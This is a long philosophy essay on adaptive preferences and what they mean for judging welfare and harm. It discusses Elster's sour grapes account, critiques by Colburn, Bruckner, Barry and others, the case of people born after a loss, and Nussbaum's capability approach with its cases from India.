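Adaptation tends to overshoot, so people who cannot have much often end up wanting even less than they could get. The resident who drifted has lost all interest in the woods, although 50 acres are still standing and she could walk there tomorrow. A planner can try to stop at the right point. Elster believes that happiness requires wanting somewhat more than one has, so for him that point leaves a little frustration. He disagrees here with the Buddhist view that frustration is only a source of misery.

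Adaptation also usually lowers the value a person places on what she cannot have, while character planning raises the value she places on what she can. Suppose the resident originally valued walks in the old forest at 9 and walks in the park at 5. If her preferences adapt, the forest falls to 3 and the park stays at 5. If she uses character planning, the forest stays at 9 and the park rises to 9. In both cases she no longer feels that she is missing something better, but her walks are worth 5 to her in the first case and 9 in the second. On this account, character planning is better for welfare as well as for autonomy.

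These are observations about what usually happens, and Mongin notes that Elster does not test the claim about overshooting. A test would be difficult because some cases are mixed, such as the soldier at the front, who is both adapting and planning. Mongin also points out that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, which makes it hard to express the difference between downgrading one option and upgrading another. If we know only how the resident ranks the two walks, we cannot tell whether the resident has downgraded one or upgraded the other.

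Overshooting offers a partial reply to the objection that people lose nothing by losing what they never miss. A resident who ignores the surviving woods may go without walks she would have enjoyed, so her life may be worse even if we judge it only by her feelings and satisfied wants. But this harm comes from adapting too far, so it gives no reason to object when someone adapts by exactly the right amount.

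Elster also came to think that people have limited power to plan their characters. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, he says that an earlier book of his was too enthusiastic about character planning. Some states of mind can't be reached by aiming at them directly, just as insomniacs can't fall asleep by trying to. A person may therefore try to become a Stoic and fail, or stop caring for reasons that have little to do with her efforts.

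### Signs that a preference is adaptive

The history of a want is usually hidden, so Elster looks for outward signs. If someone wants to do something and knows that she is free both to do it and not to do it, then necessity did not produce her want, though it may have other disreputable causes. Wanting many things she cannot have is also a good sign, because it suggests that she does not generally adjust her wants to her options. Having few options is grounds for suspicion, as is believing, even with many options, that the best one available is also the best thing there is.

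None of these signs is conclusive, and the last would also count against a successful Stoic. Elster therefore adds, tentatively, a formal condition. Take any two option sets, S₁ and S₂, and let the person's preferences be P₁ when S₁ is open to her and P₂ when S₂ is. Her preferences are autonomous only if there is no pair x and y such that

x is strictly better than y under P₁, and y is strictly better than x under P₂.

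A change in a person's options may make them indifferent between things they used to rank, or make them rank things they used to be indifferent between, but it must not reverse a ranking. If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries, giving up on grapes should not make him prefer strawberries to raspberries.

Elster gives the example of a man who faces a concentration camp. The rankings below are for two cases, the first where freedom is possible and the second where it is not.

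| Situation | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free civilian | Free civilian | Prisoner | Guard |
| Inside the camp | Guard | Free civilian | Prisoner |

In Elster's example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a camp than a guard. Once imprisoned, he would rather be a guard than either stay a prisoner or go free. Elster's condition rules out both reversals. If the camp had instead made him indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, but he still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would credit him with a truly Stoic mastery of himself.

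The condition identifies something real here, but it is doubtful as a general test. Learning can also reverse a ranking, as when a farmer tries a machine he used to despise and finds he likes it, so the condition works only after we have used some other test to rule out learning. Mongin objects that Elster's criteria are loose and can conflict. In Elster's own example of the Industrial Revolution, workers who came to want more than they could get pass one criterion and fail the other. The condition also requires people to rank options closed to them, and possibly some they have never imagined.

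### Why the origin of a want should matter

A utilitarian might reply that the origin of a want doesn't matter as long as the want is satisfied. Elster has two answers, depending on what the utilitarian can measure.

An ordinal utilitarian knows only how people rank their options. If the labourer ranks the country first while he lives there and the city first once he has moved, the rankings give no reason to trust one over the other, so an ordinal utilitarian cannot recommend either life. A cardinal utilitarian can measure the labourer's satisfaction, and so can compare how satisfied he is with country life when he has country tastes to how satisfied he is with city life when he has city tastes. The strongest form of the objection relies on the same comparison.

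Elster accepts that this comparison gives an answer but thinks the answer is sometimes wrong. By that comparison, handing out tranquillisers on a huge scale would be better than reforms if it left people more satisfied. He thinks people do something similar to themselves when they adapt. He argues that satisfaction from resignation should not count equally with satisfaction of an autonomous want, even though the two may measure exactly the same. He also denies that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. Elster therefore concludes that "ethics needs history", meaning that judging what a satisfied preference is worth requires information about how the person came to have it.

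Elster allows that release from adaptive preferences can be good for autonomy and bad for welfare, so he need not deny that a well-adapted person's life goes well for her. He can say that she has lost something besides welfare. He would then be attacking premise 1, which ties harm to welfare, at least as much as premise 2, which says what welfare is. Holton goes further in the preface and says that the fox would have done better if someone had given him the grapes. A defective history does not establish this claim about the fox's welfare without a theory of welfare that takes history into account. Most writers agree with Elster that a rational preference must be autonomous. In *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, Costella argues that they do so because they confuse whether an adaptive preference is rational with whether it contributes to well-being.

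### Autonomy as a remainder

Although much depends on autonomy, Elster says openly that he has no definition of it. In *The Market and the Forum*, he compares autonomy in desires to judgement in beliefs. We cannot define good judgement precisely either, but we can recognise people who weigh scattered evidence without giving any of it undue importance. Similarly, autonomous preferences are those that irrelevant causes have not shaped. Elster calls this explanation "singularly unhelpful" and improves on it by listing such causes. People may adapt to what is possible, to what others do, or to what they have always done, or they may be driven to differ from any of these.

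The list concerns how a person came to have a desire, not whether the desire is good. Someone may acquire a kind wish by conforming to her neighbours, and Elster cannot rule out that someone else's spite is autonomous. In *Sour Grapes* he settles for treating as autonomous whatever desires remain after eliminating those that the bad mechanisms produced. This lets him criticise clear cases without a definition of autonomy, but he admits that he cannot be confident that the remaining desires are autonomous.

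Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds this circular. If adaptation is on the list of bad mechanisms because it undermines autonomy, and autonomy is whatever is left when the bad mechanisms are gone, we still don't know why adaptation is on the list. The charge seems right, though a list without a definition can still be useful. Doctors recognised many diseases before anyone could define health. But such a list can't settle disputes about what belongs on it, and defenders of adaptation deny that adaptation does.

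### Colburn's test

The same gap makes it hard to say why character planning is acceptable and sour grapes is not, because limited options lead to a change of preference in both. Colburn finds three possible answers in Elster and rejects each.

Elster sometimes calls adaptation a causal process and character planning deliberate engineering. But deliberate actions have causes too, so being caused doesn't distinguish adaptation from planning.

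Elster also says that adaptation happens unconsciously. Colburn replies that most preferences form that way. Hardly anyone consciously cultivates a desire for dinner or sleep, and only a very austere ideal of autonomy would find fault with those desires.

The most promising answer is that drives produce adaptation, while higher-order preferences guide planning. This fits the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order values. Colburn objects with an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and also wants not to have such disobedient wishes. If she suppresses her reluctance, a higher-order preference has guided her, but few people would call the result autonomous. She may have come to value obedience because her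 society offered independent women so little. Adaptation can therefore affect the same higher-order preferences that were supposed to make other preferences autonomous. Elster had noticed that second-order wants can lack autonomy, as in addiction to willpower, but he did not think such cases were central.

Colburn starts instead from a positive account of autonomy, in which a person is autonomous when she decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. To decide for herself, she must be disposed to endorse her values on reflection, and that reflection must be independent. Covert influence destroys that independence. An influence is covert when it explains a person's preference only as long as she is unaware that it does.

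His clearest illustration is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People leave their seats wanting ice cream and would say they want it because it is delicious. If they are then told about the advertisements, they may still want ice cream for reasons of their own, or they may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the hidden advertisements no longer fully explain a preference they sincerely hold. The fox likewise cannot think "I believe these grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on believing it, whereas the Stoic can fully acknowledge why he changed and carry on as before.

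This improves on Elster's account because it does not count ordinary hunger as a defective preference, since knowing why one is hungry does not make the hunger go away. It also suggests a practical test, which is to tell the person how her preference arose and see whether she can still hold it for reasons of her own.

But Colburn's claim that adaptation is always covert depends on the fox having a story about the grapes. Holton's better fox, who has just stopped wanting them, happens not to know why, but he could learn that he lost interest because he couldn't have any and remain uninterested. Colburn could insist that adaptation is unconscious by definition, so a fox who knows about it no longer counts. That would save the claim but exclude many people who know they have adapted to their circumstances. If the resident who drifted says "I suppose I stopped caring because the trees were gone"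 and shrugs, she probably passes Colburn's test even though she would fail Elster's.

Colburn's solution also assumes that autonomy as he defines it is valuable, and he acknowledges that someone who denies this will not be persuaded by the argument. Character planning may use covert methods even when the decision to undertake it is not covert. For example, a person could knowingly ask an expert to change her desires by techniques she will not notice.

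### Do adaptive preferences need a defence at all?

Few writers dismiss adaptive preferences entirely, as Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, and some think Elster began from the wrong presumption. A student might fail to get into medical school, become a nurse, and come to love nursing. Her rejection led to this preference, and she may have disparaged medicine a little along the way, but it would still be odd to tell her that her satisfaction in her work is suspect.

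The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many preferences of this kind. He starts by presuming that adaptive preferences are rational, and uses the person's own appraisal to separate the worthy ones from the unworthy. If the nurse endorses her preference when she reflects on it, she has good reason to pursue it, whatever its origin. Bruckner does not require her to know everything about a doctor's life, because that would be too much to ask. But he does not think just any reflection is enough, because a person might reflectively endorse circular preferences, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. He leaves open how much reflection is needed. He also resists the view that someone who aims very low to avoid frustration is wasting her life.

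Friedman's obedient wife is a problem for this view as well, since she approves of her own obedience. Colburn's independence condition is meant for such cases. He agrees that endorsement matters but denies that it is sufficient, because the mechanism that shaped the preference may also have shaped the approval. Bruckner's view has the advantage that outsiders cannot overrule a person's considered opinion of her own life, but the more thoroughly she has adapted, the more likely she is to pass its test.

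Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, whereas sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains the idea, sour grapes changes someone's attitude to a particular thing without changing her reasons about things of that kind. The fox still loves sweet grapes in general but cannot explain why these are an exception. The philosopher David Zimmerman objects that focusing on the content of preferences overlooks some important variants of adaptation. A test of coherence would certainly miss a thorough adaptation, since a fox that stopped liking fruit altogether would have consistent tastes.

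In *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, Sandven (1999) rejects Elster's view most sweepingly, denying that adjusting desires to what one can achieve is incompatible with autonomy or rationality. Sandven attributes the conflict Elster sees to a defective picture of human experience, and finds the same defect in rational choice theory generally.

The tests give different results for the two versions of the old resident. The resident who planned passes all of them, provided she still approves of her decision and it fits with her other attitudes.

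| View | What a preference must pass | The resident who drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | No drive working behind her back fitted it to her options | Fails |
| Colburn | She would endorse it on reflection, and its explanation does not depend on her being unaware of it | Fails if she believes her story about the midges only because she cannot see where it came from; may pass if she can admit the real cause and remain indifferent |
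| Bovens | It fits coherently with her other preferences and her reasons for them | Fails if she still loves old woods everywhere else; may pass if she has gone off woods altogether |
| Bruckner | She endorses it when she appraises it herself | Passes if she reflects and approves |
| Sandven | No special test, since adapting to what is possible does not in itself count against a preference | Passes, unless something other than adaptation is wrong with it |

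## Does the sour-grapes analysis apply to people born after the loss?

The old resident loved the woods before she lost interest in them, just as the fox wanted the grapes before he called them sour. Suppose the town kept voting away the woods until none were left, and her granddaughter was born later. The granddaughter likes the riverside park, has never been in a wood and has no wish to visit one. She has not talked herself out of wanting the woods, so it is not obvious that Elster's criticism applies to her.

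On a narrow reading of Elster, a preference is adaptive only if the person gave up an earlier desire because she could not satisfy it. On a wide reading, a preference is adaptive if limited options explain it, even if she never preferred anything else. The granddaughter's indifference to woods is adaptive on the wide reading but not on the narrow one.

The fable favours the narrow reading, that the sour-grapes analysis applies only to people who wanted what they cannot have. Karavolas (2017), in *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy*, even tells a version in which the fox used to eat the grapes, until they grew out of his reach. Elster's account also supports this reading, since it holds that people adapt to relieve frustration, and someone who never wanted the thing has none.

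However, Elster's wording is broader than his mechanism. He writes of adaptive preference "formation" and adds that in some cases it will be a change, which implies that it need not be. One of his examples also fits this broader reading better. He says that modernisation changes the relative prestige of old occupations as well as adding new ones, and he treats this as a reversal of rankings of the kind that casts doubt on a person's autonomy. Yet many of the people who rank the occupations afterwards were not there to rank them before, so their own rankings have not reversed.

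The wide reading counts too many preferences as adaptive. As Karavolas points out, nobody chooses from unlimited options, and even siblings with identical upbringings have different options. If limited options were enough to make a preference adaptive, every preference would be adaptive and the word would no longer identify a fault. Karavolas therefore counts a preference as adaptive only if the person is unaware that her options shaped it. Someone raised on mild food can recognise that she might have liked spicy food had she grown up with it, so her taste is an ordinary one. On this view, the granddaughter's indifference might stop being adaptive after a single conversation about her childhood.

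The narrow reading also covers more people than it first seems to. A labourer's son in the eighteenth century could see that the squire had books and a horse. He might want them at eight and have stopped wanting them by twelve, so each generation of labourers could repeat the fox's experience. But that can happen only while someone they can see still has the option. Once an option has closed for everyone, children are much less likely to want it and be disappointed.

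### Britain before and after the Industrial Revolution

Elster's fullest example spans several generations. In his essay for the Sen and Williams collection, he asks whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. Historians who debate how living standards changed between 1750 and 1850 look at real wages, death rates, illness and employment. Elster thinks they should also ask what people wanted, because wants may have risen faster than the means of satisfying them.

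He imagines three states of society: the pre-industrial one, the industrial one that replaced it, and a possible third in which the benefits of industry are larger or reach more people. He supposes that, judged by pre-industrial preferences, the pre-industrial state is the best of the three. Judged by industrial preferences, the third state comes first, the industrial state second and the pre-industrial state last. If we leave out the third state and put the other two at the ends of the period, the rankings look like this:

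| | Life in 1750 | Life in 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Most people in 1750 | Rank it first | Rank it second |
| Most people in 1850 | Rank it second | Rank it first |

A utilitarian who can only count preferences finds a majority for each way of life and has no reason to favor either majority.

A utilitarian who can measure satisfaction can judge whether the change from 1750 to 1850 was for the better. Suppose, on an invented scale and with equal populations, that average satisfaction is 60 for people with the tastes of 1750 living in 1750. For people with the tastes of 1850 living in 1850 it is 55, because they now want things they cannot yet afford. If they were sent back to 1750 with their new tastes, it would be 30. The change was then for the worse, although nobody in 1850 would want to reverse it. Elster stipulates a case like this and finds it plausible enough, though he does not claim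 that history went that way. People do say that they were happier before they had some new thing but would be miserable without it now.

Elster rejects the verdict. He agrees with Friedrich Engels that the old rural life, however cosy, was "not worthy of human beings". On his view, people who want more than they have are no longer adjusting their wants to fit their options. They can therefore be more frustrated but also more autonomous, and the gain in autonomy may be worth the loss in satisfaction. He accepts that the pursuit of material goods becomes an addiction past some point, but denies that people had reached that point in the early stages of industrialisation.

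Nothing in the example suggests that the villagers of 1750 had once wanted an industrial life and given up on it. Elster still treats the new wants as a release from adaptive preferences. This implies that the villagers' contentment was adaptive, so the example makes sense only on the wide reading.

Reversing the example gives the objection about future generations. A society with a satisfaction level of 55 could close some options, wait for people with simpler tastes to grow up, and reach 60. If satisfaction is the only measure, that is progress. Elster's reason for denying that the original change was a loss is also a reason for denying that the reverse change would be a gain.

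Elster admits that the frustration of 1850 might have come from unrealistic hopes instead of higher wants. A utilitarian could then say that, with realistic expectations, people would have been no worse off than before, and the conflict between welfare and autonomy would disappear. Elster answers that even a modest, realistic chance of getting ahead may be enough to make people acutely dissatisfied. He also doubts that the case for utilitarianism should depend on such facts. But he says he has "less than perfect confidence" in both replies.

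### Barry's review

Brian Barry reviewed *Sour Grapes* in the London Review of Books in 1983, before he came up with his astroturf example. He thought Elster had tried to discuss two questions at once: whether adaptive preferences are irrational, and what is wrong with a moral theory based on satisfying wants. He found Elster's treatment of both too superficial to be convincing.

Barry first objects to the comparison in the table. Hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850, so it is unclear what anyone is supposed to be comparing. Elster's formal version hides this difficulty by giving the same number of people one set of preferences before the change and another after it. With real populations, we would have to match each person in 1850 with a counterpart in 1750, and many people in 1850 would be left over.

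Suppose we manage the matching and ask someone in 1850 whether he would rather be himself as he is now, or himself in the situation of a man called Joe Higgins around 1750. Barry imagines him saying that he would find Higgins's life pretty tough, but that it would probably have been all right if he had grown up as Higgins. Barry sees no reason to think this answer decides anything. We could instead ask whether he would rather *be* Joe Higgins, but then it is hard to say who "he" would be. Barry suggests that the best version is to ask whether he thinks Higgins was happier than he is. That is a sensible question, but answering it requires comparing amounts of happiness, which we cannot get from counting preferences.

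Barry's view is therefore close to Bykvist's rule about attitudes to a life a person never leads. Neither the granddaughter's indifference to woods nor her grandmother's horror at a town without them shows which of the two is better off.

Barry also thinks Elster assumes that people do well when they have few unsatisfied wants, and asks why we should not count satisfied wants instead. Suppose a villager has 10 wants and satisfies 9, while a mill worker has 30 and satisfies 20. The villager has fewer unsatisfied wants, 1 against 10, but the mill worker has more satisfied ones, 20 against 9. If we count satisfied wants, raising people to want very little is a poor way to make them well off, and a utilitarian can say so without mentioning autonomy.

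Elster can reply that his example specifies only total utility, so it holds however utility is measured. The objection about future people also holds if its defender assumes that they want as many things as their ancestors did, only different ones. The granddaughter may enjoy rowing and the cinema instead of the woods. But if she has fewer interests than her grandmother had, Barry's alternative count gives a reason to call her worse off, even though she is content.

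Barry's main objection is about causes. Elster says adaptation is a causal process that takes place without the person's awareness, but he also grants that every desire has causes. Barry asks why we should then call spontaneous adaptation irrational rather than non-rational but fortunate. Most people acquire a taste for what they can get and lose the taste for what they cannot, and Barry sees nothing wrong with that.

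Barry agrees that some cases of adaptation look irrational, and infers that they must have an extra feature, which he suggests is self-delusion. If the fox really believes that the grapes are sour, he is deceiving himself. But in Barry's typical case of adaptation, people in 1850 liked knick-knacks more and poaching less than people in 1750 did, and nobody had to deceive himself for that to happen. If Barry is right, a century of ordinary adaptation produces people whose preferences are no more defective than anyone else's.

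He later remarks that something horrible would have happened to people who lived with plastic trees and electronic birds and did not miss the real ones. This is harder to defend than it looks, because his own earlier argument implies that adapted tastes are not horrible in themselves. He would have to show either that these people are deluded or that something is wrong with the life they have come to like.

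### What Elster can answer

One answer to Barry's challenge is Colburn's account of covert influence, on which a cause undermines autonomy if it explains a preference only while the person is unaware of it. A desire can then have the wrong sort of causal history even though all desires have causes. But the account largely fails to cover Elster's example. A Victorian who likes knick-knacks can learn that he likes them because the shops are full of them, and go on liking them. In practice, Colburn's test picks out much the same cases as Barry's appeal to self-delusion, and most people born after a loss are not among them.

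Elster could also drop the charge of irrationality and keep his argument that satisfied wants are a poor test of justice. Holton sharpens this point in his preface to Elster's book, arguing that if preferences adapt without limit, whatever we do will satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy them gives no guidance. This argument holds whether or not anyone gave up an earlier desire, and it may be strongest for people not yet born, whose wants have yet to form.

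A defender of the objection can accept this, since "either will do" is an answer. Elster thinks a theory of justice should do better. He allows that two alternatives can be equally good, but says a tie should mean something and not be an artefact of the theory. Here the tie is suspect, because the people who close an option also cause the indifference that makes closing it look harmless. That is a good reason not to accept their successors' contentment as proof that closing the option was not wrong, but it is not yet a reason to think the successors lost anything.

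### Putting the granddaughter through the tests

Elster's test for telling adaptation from learning is to restore the old situation and see whether the old preference comes back. The granddaughter, born after the loss, has no old preference, so the test doesn't apply to her as he designed it.

A substitute would be to send her to live beside a forest abroad for a few years and then bring her home. If she comes to love the forest and still longs for it after she returns, she has learned something. If the longing fades once she is back by the river, she probably adapted both times. Even this substitute is impossible for an option that has vanished everywhere, such as watching an extinct bird.

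Elster's formal condition, that a change of options should not reverse a person's ranking, is also hard to apply to someone born after the loss. It compares one person's preferences under two option sets, and she has had only one. Her grandmother once preferred the woods to the park and she prefers the park, but the condition doesn't cover differences between two people.

The granddaughter does fail one of Elster's outward tests, because she thinks the best walk open to her is also the best there is. This is only grounds for suspicion, but the suspicion will sometimes be justified. Elster suggests that where people rarely rise in society, they assume they have no chance of rising, so their wants may fit only the options they perceive. If there is a wood twenty miles away that nobody in town ever mentions, the granddaughter may be missing walks she would enjoy. Telling her about it might then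 help her more than analysing whether her preferences are autonomous.

Colburn's test is easier to apply, and a person born after the loss usually passes it. If someone tells her that she has no interest in woods because none were left when she was born, she can agree that this is probably true and remain uninterested, because her indifference never depended on a belief about what woods are like.

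It would be different if she had inherited such a story. Suppose her grandmother eased her own disappointment by telling the family for years that the woods were damp and full of midges, and the granddaughter believes it. The granddaughter has had no disappointment of her own, but her attitude still rests on her grandmother's sour grapes. She passes if her attitude would survive learning how the story began, and fails otherwise.

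The granddaughter passes the endorsement test most easily, but passing it is the least significant. When asked to appraise her preference for the park, she reflects and approves of it, which satisfies Bruckner's test. Colburn allows that behaviour can show an endorsement a person has never put into words, but his example is a gifted pianist and geneticist who chooses to work on a cure for cancer. The geneticist's choice shows what she values because she knew she could have had a musical career. The granddaughter's walks by the river show that she prefers the river to staying at home, but not how she would choose between the river and a wood, because she has never had that choice.

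Most of the criticism of the fox does not apply to someone born after the loss. Frustration did not cause her preference, she need not be deceiving herself, and she may have formed her tastes from what was around her as autonomously as anyone does. On the wide reading, her preference still counts as adaptive, but so do nearly all preferences, and calling hers defective requires a further reason.

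Elster's argument against measuring justice by satisfied preferences still applies to people born after the loss. So does his claim that ethics needs history, but the relevant history is now how the council voted, who gained from the factory and the museum, and whether anyone considered the people who would grow up without trees, rather than what happened in the mind of the person who has the preference. That history could show that the town treated its successors unfairly. To show that the granddaughter's own life is worse, a critic needs an account of what an option, such as the woods, is worth to someone who does not want it.

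## What does Nussbaum's capability critique add?

Nussbaum offers such an account in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She holds that certain opportunities matter for everyone, including people who do not want them, and that a society fails its members if it does not secure these opportunities. Several of the women she writes about had never known the things they lacked, so their position is closer to the granddaughter's than to the fox's.

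### From preferences to capabilities

Nussbaum builds on the work of Amartya Sen, who doubted that people's satisfaction is a good guide to how they are doing. Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 45.6 percent rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 percent of the widows did. None of the widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two ratings. Yet widows in India tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. A government that relied on these answers would have given the widowers priority for medical care.

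Sen proposed looking at people's capabilities, which are their real opportunities to do or be something, whether or not they take them up. He argued that being unable to get enough to eat matters in itself, not only because it leaves a person dissatisfied.

Nussbaum points out that Sen's idea of adaptation differs from Elster's in two ways. It is broader because it includes lifelong habituation as well as giving up something one used to want. It is also narrower because Sen's examples all concern basic goods such as food and health. Without this restriction, the broader idea would count almost every preference as adaptive.

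### Three cases from India

Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but also part of being a married woman, and it did not occur to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually left him, and now spends much of her time helping other battered women go to the police. Vasanti always wanted to be safe, so a preference theorist can easily explain why her marriage was bad for her. But according to Nussbaum, she lacked the idea that anyone owed her something better.

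Jayamma's adaptation went deeper. She carried bricks at a kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted women. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. Nussbaum reports that Jayamma did not protest or see any of this as wrong, and accepted it as the way things were.

In a desert area near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had not been angry about their situation. They had known no other way of living, and did not think of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they were much more discontented. They pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and kept flies off their food. When Nussbaum asked what had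 changed most, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now.

These village women are the most important case for the question of unmissed losses. They had no earlier desire for clean water to give up and, as far as Nussbaum tells us, had not persuaded themselves that dirty water was fine. Hardly anyone would deny that the water was harming them before the programme taught them to mind it.

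A defender of the objection can agree, however, because dirty water makes people ill, and illness hurts whether or not they know the cause. The strict objection applies only to people whose lives contain no extra distress or frustration. The village's lack of teachers is a better test. Illiteracy does not hurt as dysentery does, and the women had not thought the absence of teachers a bad thing. If they were worse off for it, the reason must be something other than pain.

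### Why more information is not enough

A natural reply is to count what people would want if they were better informed. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

Nussbaum thinks the last condition, a good state of mind for choosing, hides most of the value judgments. Vasanti was afraid of her husband and of destitution, and Jayamma was used to thinking that men control the money, so neither seems to have met it. But if a good state of mind means being free from fear and hierarchy and having a sense of one's own worth, Harsanyi has built values into a procedure that was supposed to do without them. He also excluded malice, envy and sadism from the calculation altogether. A malicious person may be perfectly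 well informed, so he cannot have excluded her malice on the grounds that she lacks information.

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out. In his "cognitive psychotherapy", a person repeatedly confronts her desires with established facts, without evaluative language or pressure from people she admires. Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational. He expected the process to remove attitudes that people had merely absorbed from their culture, such as contempt for garbage collecting or for marriage across racial lines. Nussbaum replies that an untaught child might also lack an aversion to cruelty or a love of free speech. The therapy therefore removes too much if it removes everything people learn by being taught what to value, and it can remove only the prejudices if somebody has already decided which attitudes those are.

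Nussbaum makes the same point with an example from the Self-Employed Women's Association in Ahmedabad, whose members make videos for other poor women. A viewer who sees a woman like herself doing a health worker's job may start to think she could do it too. Other videos, such as violent pornography, can lead women to believe that they are made for abuse. Nussbaum argues that we count only the first change as an improvement because we already value self-respect and economic independence.

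This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to have a value-free way of correcting preferences. It has less force against a preference theorist who admits that choosing a procedure involves values. But even that theorist must explain what informing future people would involve, and why that is the right way to do it, before claiming that they would be content if fully informed.

### The child who stops wanting to fly

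Nussbaum also argues that Elster condemns too many preferences. Many children want to fly like birds and later drop the wish. Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and a short adult may once have dreamed of playing professional basketball. These people changed what they wanted because they saw they could not have it, not through deliberate character planning. Their new preferences are therefore suspect by Elster's standards, but the change did them no harm and probably left them better off.

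People under feudalism who never hoped for political equality may have gone through exactly the same psychological process as people who don't hope to fly. For Nussbaum, the difference is in what they went without, since people have a right to political equality but not to fly. Elster cannot draw this distinction without an account of what people are entitled to, and he does not give one.

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) takes no stand on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Nussbaum could accept this. On her account, a person's situation is bad because of what she lacks, and adaptation explains why her contentment is poor evidence of how she is doing.

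The granddaughter could love the riverside park and still lack something that people ought to have, so a critic of the objection does not need to find anything wrong with her love of it.

### The list and its thresholds

If neither better information nor the history of a preference can separate harmless adaptations from harmful ones, a critic needs an account of central goods. Nussbaum starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and considers what a person must be able to do to live one. She arrives at a list of ten central capabilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, she wants nations to write them into their constitutions and guarantee each of them to everyone up to a certain threshold.

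For each capability, the last column of the table gives an option whose loss would probably leave people below the threshold even if they did not mind.

| Capability | What a person should be able to do | Option closed |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Live a life of normal length | Surviving common childhood diseases |
| Bodily health | Be healthy, well fed and sheltered | Getting clean water |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely and be safe from assault | Leaving a violent marriage |
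| Senses, imagination and thought | Use her mind in ways that education has developed | Learning to read |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and form attachments without overwhelming fear | Growing up with people who stay |
| Practical reason | Form her own idea of a good life and plan for it | Questioning the life she was born into |
| Affiliation | Live with others as an equal | Mixing freely across lines of caste |
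| Other species | Live in relation to animals, plants and nature | Any contact with living things other than people |
| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation | Having any free time |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, hold property and seek work on equal terms | Voting or owning land |

Nussbaum regards the ten as distinct, so that having plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that each has a threshold of 50 on an invented scale. One society scores 90 on nine of them and 20 on control over one's environment, for an average of 83. Another scores 55 on all ten. The first has much the higher average, but it fails its citizens and the second does not. Formally, a society meets the standard only if, for every person and every capability i,

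cᵢ ≥ tᵢ,

where cᵢ is how much of the capability she has and tᵢ is its threshold. This differs from the comparative account of harm, on which a child who loses a skill may still come out ahead if she enjoys her life more.

Nussbaum's goal is for people to have opportunities, whether or not they use them. Someone who fasts for religious reasons can eat if she chooses, so she has a capability that a starving person lacks. Nussbaum stops at opportunity out of respect for people, since a state that made them eat well, vote and play would be running their lives.

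However, a real opportunity requires more than the absence of a ban. Nearly every child is born with the capacity to learn to read, but she cannot read until someone teaches her, and even then she needs books. A society can therefore close off reading by no longer teaching it, even if it keeps all its books.

Opportunity can also be hard to observe. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a LibreTexts chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a survey of British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, earlier deprivation strongly influenced who chose to stay. Someone who looked only at the opportunity would have attributed the difference to taste.

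### What desire is still good for

Nussbaum does not count all preferences equally when choosing basic political principles. She disregards people's habit of not wanting a capability on her list, but takes their habit of wanting one into account. This would be dogmatic if the list had no support apart from her own convictions.

Nussbaum does give desire a supporting role. Women who have learned to read, found clean water or stood up to a violent husband do not want to go back. Elster considers this kind of one-way change a mark of learning rather than adaptation. Some women do return to the veil or to life at home after trying something else, but Nussbaum points out that they are choosing how to use their freedom. They rarely campaign to take the choice away from everyone. Hamida Khala, a Pakistani woman she describes, regretted giving up the veil but still fiercely opposed making it compulsory.

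People's refusal to reverse a change is weaker evidence than Nussbaum suggests. In Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution, the people of 1850 would refuse to return to 1750 even if they were less satisfied than their ancestors. People who get used to a luxury often refuse to give it up too, but nobody thinks human dignity requires that luxury. The women's refusal to go back therefore supports Nussbaum's list only alongside an independent argument that literacy and safety are important.

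### Did the women want clean water all along?

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) argues that none of these cases gives us a reason to abandon the preference-satisfaction view. Baber thinks Nussbaum confuses preferences with felt desires. A felt desire is a yearning, and going without its object is frustrating. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information, so a person can prefer something without yearning for it or even having heard of it.

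Baber sets out Jayamma's preferences, from best to worst, like this:

1. A better job and no frustration
2. Her present job and no frustration
3. Her present job and frustration

Jayamma had no better job on offer, so not getting upset was the best she could do. Vasanti would have liked a home without beatings best, but she preferred a home with occasional beatings to destitution, and wrongly believed those were her only choices. Her family took her back, contrary to custom, and she left her husband once she knew they would. Neither woman preferred to be mistreated. The women near Mahabubnagar asked for better conditions once they learned these were possible, so on Baber's reading they were asking for what they had preferred all along.

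Baber contrasts Nussbaum's women with the hostages in the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, some of whom grew attached to their captors and defended them after being released. The hostages' preferences did change, and they were not eager to escape when they had the chance, whereas Nussbaum's women took better options once they believed they could have them.

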